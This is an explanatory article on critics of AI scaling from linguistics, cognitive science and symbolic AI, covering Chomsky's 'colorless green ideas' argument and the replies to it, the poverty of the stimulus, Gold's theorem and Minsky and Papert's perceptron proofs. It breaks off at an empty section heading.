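# Skeptics of scaling from symbolic AI, linguistics and cognitive science

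## What the skeptics doubt, and the ideas needed to follow them

Skeptics of scaling question whether making statistical learning systems larger and training them on more data can ever produce human language, human reasoning or general intelligence, and what it would prove if it did. Most are linguists, cognitive scientists or researchers in symbolic AI, which gives machines explicit symbols and rules to work with. Today they usually criticize language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These systems learn to assign probabilities to text, generally by predicting the next word or piece of a word.

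In 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in The New York Times that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Quanta Magazine, in *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* (2025), interpreted this to mean that language models may use language well but can't analyze it. The linguists Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes tested a similar claim in *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised in 2025 to include newer systems). They gave four models sentences to diagram that had clauses inside other clauses, such as "The astronomy the ancients we revere studied was not separate from astrology." OpenAI's o1 correctly identified which clause was inside which, then added another layer (the ancients now "lived in lands we cherish"). The linguists also made up 30 miniature languages of 40 words each, which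 o1 could not have seen before, and asked for their sound rules. In one language, o1 correctly stated that a vowel turns breathy after a certain class of consonants. The other models did far worse.

The skeptics had published an answer before o1 existed. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A child hears at most about ten million a year. At that rate, the child would need 30,000 years to hear as many, yet three-year-olds already produce sentences that mostly follow the grammar of the language around them.

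Both sides can be right, because a network could have the ability that the diagrams are evidence for and still need that many tokens of training text to learn it.

### Four claims

A capability claim holds that scaled learning will never be able to do some task. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues made one in *Structures, Not Strings* (2015). English speakers accept "Guess which politician your interest in clearly appeals to", where "which politician" fills two gaps, after "in" and after "to", but they reject "Guess which politician clearly loves your interest in". Such sentences are so rare in real speech that speakers can't have learned the difference from hearing many examples. Everaert and colleagues wrote that applying statistical tools to huge collections of text to work out how these gaps behave "will not work".

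That remark could mean that no statistical learner will ever tell the good sentences from the bad, or that a linguist who runs statistics over a corpus won't find out *why* the bad ones are bad. A test could refute the first claim but has no bearing on the second. Elsewhere they say more plainly that statistical approaches to unanalyzed text "fail to distinguish these cases properly". They also tried Google Translate in June 2015, and it turned the French for "the apple eats the boy" into "the boy eats the apple", the likelier string of English words. This is decent evidence about a translation service of 2015 but weak evidence about what every later system must do. More recently, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, report that OpenAI's o3-mini-high failed to generalize basic phrase structure rules, but one model's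 failure doesn't show that every later model will fail too.

Some skeptics make an efficiency claim, that scaled learning needs far more data or experience than a person does. The 30,000 years are an example. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a human learner needs 10 to 100 million words, while current models need trillions. They add that models trained on human amounts are less impressive. A network that could learn from less text would help with this objection in a way that more diagrams from o1 would not.

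Skeptics who make an explanation claim argue that a network's success would not explain how human minds work. Kodner and colleagues ask whether knowing how to build jets should lead us to conclude that birds burn jet fuel. They also borrow an example of two clocks, one digital and one analog, that look the same from outside. Someone who had opened only the digital clock would be wrong to infer that the other works the same way. This objection would apply even to a flawless language model. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that a hard problem with many competing constraints probably has few solutions, so two systems that both solve it may well have something in common inside. Their precedent is vision, where a network that engineers built only to label photographs developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex.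 They admit that the evidence for language is not yet as clear.

A sufficiency claim holds that scale alone is not enough and must be combined with symbols, built-in knowledge or search. Suppose a language model gets long multiplications wrong until its engineers let it use a calculator. A skeptic will say that the calculator supplied what scale hadn't. A system that joins a neural network to explicit symbolic parts is called neurosymbolic. Systems that rely on scale alone are hard to find for comparison because, as Griffiths and colleagues note, developers already train models on computer code and use symbolic checkers to train them in reasoning.

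The four labels are editorial, and the skeptics don't sort their objections this way. But most of the quarrels come from answering one claim with evidence about another. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that the success of language models refuted Chomsky's approach to language. Much of the reply by Kodner and colleagues concerns how much data the models needed and whether prediction counts as explanation. A reader could accept all of Piantadosi's examples of what models can do and still be unconvinced on both points.

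### Networks, next words and scale

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by links, and each link has a number attached, its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the link it arrives on, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming signals, the w's are the weights, and f is some fixed function. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Whatever the network learns is stored in the weights rather than written in by a programmer.

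For a language model, the desired output is the next token. Given "The keys to the cabinet", the network produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the training text continues with "are", the algorithm adjusts the weights so that "are" becomes a bit more probable after words like those. It repeats this step through the rest of the text, over trillions of tokens for a large model.

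These probabilities don't measure grammar alone, because they also depend on how common the words are. Futrell and Mahowald give the example of the ungrammatical "Snails died the old", which has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ under the model GPT-2. The grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets about 2⁻⁵⁵, some 64 times less, because its words are rarer. So researchers keep the rest of the sentence the same and compare only the word being tested, such as "are" against "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". In one such test, GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability every time when the subject was plural, and 79% of the time when it was singular. People get 85% on the task. Much of the evidence about grammar in language models comes from pairs like these.

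Scaling increases the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the amount of computation. The number of parameters, which are mostly weights, rose from 94 million in ELMo, a 2018 language model, to 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. By the count of Kodner and colleagues, training text grew from 3.3 billion tokens for the model BERT to 300 billion for GPT-3 in about a year. Computation also increases because more weights and more text require more arithmetic.

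The scaling hypothesis is the claim that enlarging general learning systems in these ways is the main thing needed for general intelligence. Other things can still matter, such as the network's design. Griffiths and colleagues credit part of the recent progress to one design, the transformer, which lets information at one position in a text direct attention to another position. A skeptic can accept that larger models have predicted text better so far, expect that to continue, and still doubt that better prediction is enough for general intelligence. Beguš gave Quanta Magazine a conditional prediction. He thinks models will eventually surpass people in language skills if improvement is only a matter of more computing power and more data.

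### Inductive bias and unfamiliar data

Any set of examples fits more than one generalization. Griffiths and colleagues imagine learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked which other strings might be. One offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line, and another offers "3,4 -> 3", because it shares characters with the original. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data.

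Both sides of the dispute rely on the idea of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Futrell and Mahowald, who are friendly to language models, compare a learner without it to a runner with no starting point, since it makes no sense to ask how far either could get. Kodner and colleagues, who are skeptical of the models, insist that neural networks also have strong biases, though poorly understood ones. The two sides disagree about what kind of bias language requires. Generative linguists have long argued that children need biases specific to language, because what they hear is compatible with grammars other than the one they learn (the poverty of the stimulus). Such a bias might be a hard limit that leaves the learner unable to represent certain grammars. Futrell and Mahowald think a soft preference for simpler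 hypotheses may be enough, even in a learner that could in principle represent almost anything.

A learner's biases are most visible when the test data differ from the training data. Data are in distribution if they resemble the training examples in the ways that matter to the task, and out of distribution if they don't. Kodner and colleagues recall networks that appeared to detect skin cancer in photographs but were responding to rulers and surgical ink, which happened to be in the pictures of cancers. Such networks work on similar photographs but fail on ones without the rulers and ink.

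In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues built a cleaner test for language, which Futrell and Mahowald describe. They trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. Two rules fit such text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or it agrees with the nearest noun before it. They then tested the networks on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the rules give different answers. The networks preferred "is", as a person would, though they had never seen a subject separated from its verb. Ahuja and colleagues could be sure of that because they controlled the training text. It is usually very hard to say what is out of distribution for a model trained on much of the internet, which is why Beguš and his co-authors invented languages.

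### Rules with variables, and steps written out

A symbolic system stores discrete symbols in explicit structures and applies rules to those structures. The rules matter because they contain variables, that is, slots that anything of the right type can fill. Everaert and colleagues give a tiny grammar:

NP → Det N (PP)
PP → Prep NP

A noun phrase is a determiner and a noun, optionally followed by a prepositional phrase, and a prepositional phrase is a preposition followed by a noun phrase. These rules allow "a man" and "a man on the moon". Because each rule refers to the other, they also allow "a girlfriend of the man from the team", and there is no longest noun phrase. A list of observed patterns would need a new entry for every longer phrase.

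N in this grammar stands for any noun, so the rule applies in full to a newly coined noun, with no practice. An ordinary network has no labeled slot of this kind, and how it treats the new word depends on how its weights process the word and its surroundings. Many of the arguments about symbols are about whether a network can get the same reliability some other way. One of them concerns systematicity, the fact that a mind able to think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

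Reasoning models complicate the contrast. These are language models trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that turn out well), to write out intermediate steps before answering. Asked for 17 × 24, a plain language model may have to give the answer immediately, in its next token or two. A reasoning model first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them to get 408. It still works by next-token prediction, but each line it writes becomes part of the input for later lines, so the text serves as scratch paper. Beguš and his co-authors speculate that o1, a reasoning model, outperforms the others because of these steps, which resemble the way a linguist works through a problem. It is debatable whether this counts as more scale. A reasoning model uses more computation on each answer, in line with the scaling hypothesis, but it also looks rather like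 the step-by-step procedure that symbolic researchers were asking for.

### Who the skeptics are

Generative linguists study the system of rules that they think every speaker has without being aware of it. Everaert and colleagues want to know what knowledge of language consists of, how children acquire it, and how people use it. Their questions don't include how to build a machine that talks. They grant that ignoring sentence structure may be acceptable "for a practical business solution", but think it is a mistake in a science. So even when these linguists make a capability claim, they usually want to draw a conclusion about the mind.

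Cognitive scientists study how people learn and reason, especially how they learn so much from so little. Babies seem to be born inclined to track objects and look for causes. In a passage that Futrell and Mahowald quote, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues wrote in 2011 of a "strong consensus" in cognitive science and AI that symbols and structures are essential for thought. The field is more divided now. Griffiths and his co-authors, who work across psychology, linguistics and computer science, argue that neural networks have undermined the older case for symbols in the mind, but they concede that there are clear gaps between the networks and people.

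Researchers in symbolic and neurosymbolic AI want a machine that works even on unfamiliar problems. The sufficiency claim matters most to them, and they treat it as an engineering claim about what else the system needs. The camps overlap a good deal. For example, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent advocate of neurosymbolic systems, co-wrote a paper with Murphy and colleagues that mentions linguistic structure in its title and begins with what a successful artificial general intelligence would need.

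## 1957–1980: Chomsky's case against statistical models of language

The statistical models that Chomsky first attacked were far simpler than today's. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had described them in 1948, and linguists now call them n-gram models. Such a model counts which words follow which in a body of text, then predicts each word from the one, two or three before it. The number of probabilities it needs grows quickly as it looks further back. Peter Norvig, formerly Google's director of research, calculates in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that looks back two words has 10¹⁵ probabilities to fill in.

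### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, asked whether statistics of this kind could separate the grammatical sentences of English from everything else. He offered two strings of words:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

His argument has four steps.

1. Presumably neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation or writing.
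2. So any statistical model must rule both out as equally "remote" from English.
3. But English speakers can tell that (1) is grammatical and (2) isn't. They read (1) with the intonation of a normal sentence and (2) like a list of unrelated words, and they find (1) much easier to remember.
4. So being grammatical is not the same as being statistically close to English.

Both strings are nonsense, so meaning cannot explain the difference between them. Chomsky also considered the reply that someone might say (1) in a far-fetched context but would never say (2). He answered that this only restates the difference that needs explaining.

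Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models give "no particular insight" into some basic problems of syntax. He was more careful in a footnote, where he wrote that he would not call a better link between statistics and syntax unthinkable, but that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws. The footnote had much less influence than the conclusion. According to Pullum (2011), in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures*, statistical work on grammar virtually disappeared for thirty years.

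### Pereira's calculation

The mistake is in step 2. Pereira (2000) explains in *Formal grammar and information theory* that the two strings come out equal only if a model gives zero probability to everything it hasn't seen. A model that takes its probabilities straight from the counts does this, and it then fits chance features of its sample and predicts new text badly. The usual remedy is smoothing, which sets aside some probability for unseen events. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out one way to do this, which Good published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book.

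Pereira, a computer scientist then at AT&T, used a model that predicts the next word through a hidden class:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), summed over the classes c

Here x is one word, y is the next, and c is one of 16 classes, which aren't defined in advance. A training algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make a collection of newspaper text as likely as possible, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar class probabilities. The model can then give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the pair never appeared in the training text, provided that words like "green" often came before words like "ideas". For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the model needs 320,000 entries, compared with 100 million for a full table of word pairs.

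Multiplying the probabilities word by word, Pereira found that the first sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than the second.

By 2000 Chomsky's sentence was famous and might have appeared in the newspapers. To rule this out, Norvig trained a cruder model, with smoothing but no classes, on books from 1800 to 1954 that Google had scanned. He still got a ratio of about 10,000. He also points out that every two-word piece of the sentence had certainly occurred before, which makes step 1 doubtful as well.

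So Chomsky was wrong that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike. His claim that ranking all strings of a given length by probability would leave grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list has held up better. GPT-2, for example, assigns a higher probability to "Snails died the old" than to "The ancient crustaceans expired." Comparing matched sentences avoids this problem but doesn't give a probability cutoff above which every sentence is grammatical.

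Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, reads Chomsky more charitably, as rejecting the idea that people learn a language simply by storing what they hear. On this reading, Chomsky and Pereira hardly disagree, because Pereira's hidden classes supply an inductive bias that mere storage lacks. Hao may well be right about what Chomsky cared about, but this is a generous interpretation of the words "any statistical model".

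Ranking one pair of sentences correctly also falls far short of having a grammar. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (2018), Sprouse and his co-authors examined later models that use probability to predict how acceptable people find a sentence. They concluded that anyone who wants these models to compete with theories of syntax must either accept a tradeoff or modify the models to capture phenomena they miss.

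### Pairs inside pairs

Pereira's model still has a weakness that Chomsky pointed out in 1957. In strings of the form "the man who … are here", the gap can hold a verb phrase of any length. If the gap is longer than the n words a model looks at, the model never sees "man" and "are" together, and everything it does see could be part of a grammatical sentence. Chomsky had already written in the abstract of *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that increasing n brings such models no closer to matching an English grammar. If n counts as scale, this is a very early objection to scaling.

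The same abstract also rejects a larger family, the finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and produces a word whenever it moves from one state to another. Its current state is its only record of the sentence so far. N-gram models are the special case where the state is just the last few words. Other finite-state machines can keep track of words further back. Norvig's example is a sentence that begins "She never, ever, ever, ever" and eventually reaches the verb "fiddles", where "I" would need "fiddle". With enough evers, the subject is no longer among the last few words, so an n-gram model can't use it to choose the verb form. A finite-state machine can keep one set of states for "she" and another for "I", so it can produce the right form after any number of evers.

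Nesting is harder. Chomsky used frames such as "If S₁, then S₂" and "Either S₃, or S₄", in which each S is a sentence and may contain another frame. For example:

If either the tide turns or the wind drops, then we sail.

After "if either", the machine must still produce an "or" followed by a "then". After "either if", it must produce them in the opposite order. Each opening word adds a closing word to the list, so ten opening words can leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different lists. The machine needs a separate state for each list, because if two lists share a state, it will sometimes produce the wrong closing word. If there is no limit on the nesting, no fixed number of states is enough. A single rule like S → if S, then S allows nesting to any depth.

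The mathematics is sound, but it's less clear that it applies to English. Pullum found no proof in *Syntactic Structures* that English is beyond finite-state machines, and no valid one in the technical paper that the book cites. An "if" doesn't have to be followed by a "then", since people say "If it rains, we sail". Pullum also points out that a finite-state language can contain patterns that no finite-state machine could produce on their own. A machine with a single state can produce every possible string of a's and b's, including all those in which some number of a's comes before the same number of b's, but no finite-state machine can produce only those strings. Finding nested patterns in English therefore doesn't prove that English is beyond finite-state machines.

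Norvig accepts the objection to n-gram models but denies that it has anything to do with probability. A probabilistic context-free grammar takes phrase-structure rules like the one above and gives each a probability, so it can nest phrases as deeply as any grammar Chomsky would write. An ordinary grammar is a probabilistic one in which every probability is 0 or 1, so adding probabilities can't make a grammar less expressive.

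### Prediction or explanation?

In May 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the move toward learning from massive amounts of data. Chomsky complained that treating the approximation of unanalyzed data as success was "novel in the history of science", according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*. He said that you could videotape bees swarming, run enough statistics on the tapes, and predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, but that the scientists wouldn't care because they aren't trying to predict swarms.

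Chomsky did allow that statistics sometimes works, and gave the example of children finding words in running speech. In 1955 he had written that children could look for places where the next sound becomes hard to predict. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, later showed that in English this method basically finds syllables. It does much better if the learner also assumes that each word has only one main stress. Statistics is therefore sufficient once the learner starts with some knowledge of how words are built.

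Norvig wrote his essay in reply to these remarks. He agrees that engineering success isn't the goal of science, but he thinks it's evidence that a model has got something right. To see what scientists value, he went through the current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every item was more about accurate modeling than about insight. He admits his judgment may be biased, and a survey whose only judge has a stake in the result doesn't prove much.

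Norvig's argument from spelling is better. Using a trillion words of English text, he calculates that "I before E" is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers that to 75%, because of words like "science" and "society". So a simple rule can seem to explain spelling and still be inaccurate. But Norvig concedes that a big table of letter probabilities, though much more accurate, would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

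Another of Norvig's examples seems to help Chomsky more than Norvig, because it gives a good reason to want explanations. If n Supreme Court justices all shake hands with one another, the number of handshakes is n(n − 1)/2. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices would contain the same information, but Norvig remarks that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice.

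Norvig prefers probabilistic models largely because he considers the listener's task. A speaker knows what she wants to say, but a listener has to work out what she most likely meant from a noisy, ambiguous signal. That is a problem of probability whatever the grammar looks like. He thinks Chomsky overlooked this by concentrating on how people produce sentences.

Chomsky held to his position the next year in an interview with Katz (2012), *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*. He said that better statistics could approximate the whole archive of *The Wall Street Journal* ever more closely, "but you learn nothing about the language". "Nothing" is too strong, because Pereira's model learned from newspapers that one order of Chomsky's five words is far more English-like than the other, which Chomsky had thought impossible. But his claim about explanation still stands, since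 a model can predict English superbly without explaining why English has the rules it has or why children learn them so easily. Chomsky made a similar complaint about ChatGPT in his 2023 essay.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Norvig also answers an older objection, that a child can't learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds (a little over three years). He says that nobody thinks the child learns them one at a time, and that a learner can set huge numbers of them close to zero at once. Chomsky's more serious argument about learning is the poverty of the stimulus, which concerns the language a child hears rather than the time available to learn it. He made this argument after *Syntactic Structures*; Pullum notes that Chomsky made no proposals about innate grammar in the 1950s.

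Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who are critics of the argument, set it out in 2002 in a form that Hao reproduces. In paraphrase:

1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with the help of innate preparation.
2. If they learn from data alone, they can never learn anything for which they lack crucial evidence.
3. But they do learn things for which they lack crucial evidence.
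4. So they don't learn from data alone.
5. So they learn with the help of innate preparation.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weaker than the one linguists usually want. Any innate inductive bias would satisfy step 5, even one that has nothing to do with language. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with the stronger conclusion that children need specifically linguistic biases. Pereira accepts that the learner needs some bias but rejects the claim that it must be specific to language. Hao also doubts step 1, since a learner with biases can still be driven by data.

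The standard example for step 3 is the yes/no question. To turn "The subjects will be paid" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could adopt either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary (a word like "will" or "is").
- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

Both rules give "Will the subjects be paid?" They give different results for a statement with another auxiliary inside its subject, such as Chomsky's "The subjects who will act as controls will be paid." The first rule produces the ungrammatical "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" The second produces "Will the subjects who will act as controls be paid?" The first rule looks simpler, since the child only has to scan from left to right. Yet all English speakers end up with the second, even though the questions that would show a child which rule is right are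 rare. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier count in which such questions made up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children. Their own count is 0.22%.

In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged from three years two months to five years eleven months. The experimenter gave them instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". Jabba was a doll of the *Star Wars* character. A child using the first rule would have asked, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" No child did, though they made other mistakes, such as adding an extra "is" ("Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?"). Yang and colleagues report that children consistently apply the structural rule from the age of four years seven months.

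This is good evidence about which rule young children have, but much weaker evidence about where they got it, because a three-year-old who hears ten million words a year may already have heard thirty million.

### Gold's theorem

A child who did pick the wrong rule might have trouble getting rid of it. In a passage that Hao quotes, Crain and Nakayama say that hearing good sentences can lead children to add rules to their grammar, but won't necessarily make them abandon incorrect ones. Parents seldom tell a child which sentences are ungrammatical. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about learners in this position. His assumptions were:

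- A language is a set of strings, and the learner knows in advance a class of languages to which the right one belongs.
- The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the language. Every string in the language turns up at least once, in any order and with any repetitions, and no string from outside the language ever does.
- After each string, the learner guesses a language.
- The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is exactly right and never changes. It doesn't have to know that it has succeeded.
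- It must succeed on every language in the class, and on every permitted sequence.

Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The finite-state languages form such a class, and so do the languages of phrase-structure grammars.

Suppose, for example, that the only word is "ha". Language 1 contains just "ha", language 2 contains "ha" and "haha", language 3 adds "hahaha", and so on. An infinite language contains every string of "ha"s, however long. A malicious teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses language 1, as it eventually must, since language 1 might be the right one. Then he says "haha" until the learner guesses language 2, then "hahaha" until it guesses language 3, and so on forever. Over the endless lesson he produces every string, so the right answer is the infinite language, but the learner fails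 because it never stops changing its guess.

The learner could try to avoid this by guessing the infinite language at some point and never changing that guess. The teacher can then stop lengthening his laughs, so that one of the finite languages is the correct answer. Nothing he says afterward will reveal the mistake, because every short laugh also belongs to the infinite language. A single correction, such as "hahahaha is not a sentence", would reveal it, but the rules don't allow corrections. Gold showed that learners can handle much larger classes of languages if they also get examples labeled as ungrammatical.

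Some linguists took the theorem to show that children need an innate language organ. Norvig thinks it is irrelevant to children, because they aren't trying to identify a language exactly from a sequence that may be deliberately misleading. But the theorem does show that a learner with very few restrictions and no corrections needs some other help, such as innate limits on the class of possible grammars. Chomsky later proposed a finite set of grammatical switches, each with finitely many settings. Pereira replies that learnability doesn't require such a drastic limit, because some infinite classes are learnable from limited data. A finite set of options isn't always sufficient either, since searching it for a good one can take impossibly long.

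In 1969 J. J. Horning found another solution, using probability. He proved that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars, to within any chosen margin of error, from positive examples alone and without correction. The sentences now come at random, with the probabilities that the grammar gives them, so the absence of a sentence is evidence about the grammar. Suppose that speakers of the infinite laughing language say something longer than "ha" half the time. The chance of their saying "ha" a hundred times in a row is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a learner that hears this can safely settle on language 1.

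Horning's result means Gold's theorem doesn't prove that children need innate grammar, but it doesn't explain how they learn. Pereira notes that the result didn't establish how much data a learner would need. He adds that setting the probabilities of a model with hidden structure is usually computationally intractable, although researchers have made practical progress with carefully chosen models.

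### Is the evidence really missing?

Pullum and Scholz disputed step 3. They searched collections of text for the sentences that children supposedly never hear, and found them without much trouble. One from *The Wall Street Journal* was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" The matching statement is "What I'm doing is in the shareholders' best interest." Its first auxiliary is the "am" of "I'm", but the one that moves to form the question is the "is" of the main clause, so the question is evidence against the first-auxiliary rule.

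Sentences in *The Wall Street Journal* may differ from those toddlers hear. The figure of less than 0.1% comes from Julie Legate and Charles Yang's reply to Pullum and Scholz, which used speech to children. Even that share could amount to many examples. If sentences to children average five words, a child who hears ten million words a year hears two million sentences, and 0.1% of those would be 2,000. Whether hundreds of examples a year would be enough depends on the learner, so counting alone can't settle the argument.

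Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier asked in 2011 whether a learner could do without the crucial sentences altogether. They took transcripts of adults talking to one child, replaced each word with its part of speech, and scored whole grammars by Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar)

The last term favors short grammars, and the one before it favors grammars that assign little probability to sentences nobody says. A plain list of the observed sentence types fits the data perfectly but gets very long, while a tiny grammar that allows anything fits badly. With enough of the transcripts, a phrase-structure grammar scored better than both the lists and the finite-state grammars. It could also parse a kind of complicated yes/no question that didn't occur in the transcripts. The learner could represent phrase structure from the start but had no built-in preference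 for it.

That same year, Robert Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues objected that this answers a different question. A grammar that divides sentences into phrases doesn't specify how to turn a statement into a question, and a child who knew about phrases could still move the first auxiliary. That seems right, and it limits what the Bayesian learner proves. The learner worked out from ordinary speech to a child that English sentences have hierarchical structure, which many linguists had thought must be innate, but it didn't learn that the rule for questions has to use that structure. Perfors and her colleagues had written the starting grammars by hand, so they showed that the data favor phrase structure but not how a child would find it. Yang and colleagues consider the early Bayesian and n-gram learners only superficially successful, which is one reason researchers have since turned to neural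 networks trained on about as much language as a child hears.

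## 1969–1988: What Perceptrons proved and what it predicted about larger networks

*Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT, contains the best-known early proof of a limit on what a neural network can do. The proof was about pictures rather than sentences. Their target was a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had been developing since the late 1950s.

According to Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Rosenblatt's first large perceptron, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 points, 512 association units and 8 output units. Each association unit received signals from at most 40 points of the retina through fixed connections. Only the weights between the association units and the output units could change. An output unit produced a "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs passed a threshold, and a training rule adjusted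 the weights after a wrong answer. Rosenblatt and his colleagues proved that if any setting of these weights solves a task, the rule will find one after finitely many corrections.

Minsky and Papert asked which tasks have such a setting at all.

### The order of a task

Minsky and Papert thought a perceptron was interesting only if each association unit computed something simple and local, leaving the output unit to combine the results. So they classified tasks by how much of the picture an association unit must take as input.

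A predicate is a yes/no question about a figure on the retina. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any one association unit takes input from. The order of a predicate is the smallest order of any perceptron that computes it correctly for every figure. The perceptron may have any number of association units, and each may compute any function of its input points.

The question "Are more than half of the points active?" has order 1, because the output unit only has to count active points. If the retina is divided into three equal regions, A, B and C, the question "Does A have more active points than C?" also has order 1, because each point in A can have a weight of 1 and each point in C a weight of −1. The same is true for B and C. But Minsky and Papert proved that combining these two order-1 questions into "Do A and B both have more active points than C?" produces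 a question with no fixed order. The larger the retina, the more points at least one unit must take as input.

### Parity

The parity question is whether the number of active points is odd. Suppose that a perceptron of order k answers it on a retina of n points, so that its total is above the threshold for odd figures and below it for even ones. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Replace the association units with masks. A mask fires only if every point in its set is active. Any function of k points is a weighted sum of masks of k points or fewer. For example, "exactly one of x and y is active" equals x + y − 2xy, where xy is the mask for the pair.
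2. Average over symmetries. Shuffling the points doesn't change how many are active, so a shuffled copy of the perceptron is also right about every figure. Averaging the totals of all the shuffled copies gives another correct perceptron. In this one, all masks of the same size have the same weight: b₁ for single points, b₂ for pairs, and so on.
3. Count the masks that fire. If t points are active, then t single-point masks fire, t(t − 1)/2 pair masks fire, and so on. Measured from the threshold, the total is

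f(t) = b₀ + b₁t + b₂ · t(t − 1)/2 + … + bₖ · C(t, k)

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of t. This is a polynomial in t of degree k at most.

4. Count the sign changes. f must be negative at 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n, which makes n changes of sign. A polynomial of degree k can cross zero at most k times. So k is at least n, and some association unit must look at the entire retina.

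With three points, f must be negative, positive, negative and positive at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A parabola crosses zero at most twice, so units that each cover at most two points aren't enough. Adding a mask for all three points makes the task easy. The perceptron can give each single point a weight of 1, each pair −2 and the triple 4, with a threshold of ½. One active point then gives a total of 1, two give 2 − 2 = 0, and three give 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. Without the triple, three active points would give −3, and the perceptron would classify three as even.

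The weights in this example double with each point added to the mask. Minsky and Papert proved that the weights must grow at least this fast to keep the totals for odd and even figures at least 1 apart. On a retina of 400 points, some weight must be at least 2³⁹⁹, which has 121 digits. For certain other predicates, the weights grow even faster. Storing them could take more memory than storing a list of all the figures, and Minsky and Papert doubted that such a machine was making any kind of abstraction.

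### Connectedness

Minsky and Papert's other main example was deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Here too, the order grows without limit as the retina gets larger. In a passage Olazaran quotes, they say that a 100-by-100-point retina needs units that each take input from many hundreds of points.

The proof is simpler for a perceptron in which each unit takes input from only a small patch. It uses figures made of three long parallel bars. At each end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar.

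When both links are at the top, the bottom bar is loose, so the total must be below the threshold. Moving only the left link to the bottom connects the figure, so the units near the left end must raise the total above the threshold. Moving only the right link also connects the figure, so the units near the right end must do the same. When both links move, both increases apply because no unit takes input from both ends, and the perceptron again classifies the figure as connected, even though the top bar is now loose.

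An ordinary computer can solve this problem by tracing the figure step by step, and it needs so little memory that Minsky and Papert were surprised. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't see these things at a glance either, such as whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even. That is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of quick human perception, but people can count the dots if they take their time, and a perceptron has no way to do that.

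### The judgment about more layers

These theorems apply to perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each association unit sees only a limited part of the retina. Researchers already knew that networks with another layer could do more. For example, a network can compute parity on three points using three hidden units (units between the input and the output) that fire when at least one, at least two and all three points are active. With output weights of 1, −1 and 1, the total is 1 when an odd number of points is active and 0 when the number is even. The weights stay small however many points there are. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because each hidden unit sees the whole retina.

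Nobody had a good rule for training hidden units. Minsky and Papert wrote that researchers should investigate "our intuitive judgement that the extension [to multilayer networks] is sterile", and allowed that someone might yet discover a powerful learning theorem. They sounded more confident in a 1971 report for their funders, where they said they believed one kind of network with a hidden layer could do little more than a low-order perceptron. They also admitted that almost nothing was known about what such a network could compute.

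### Did the book kill the field?

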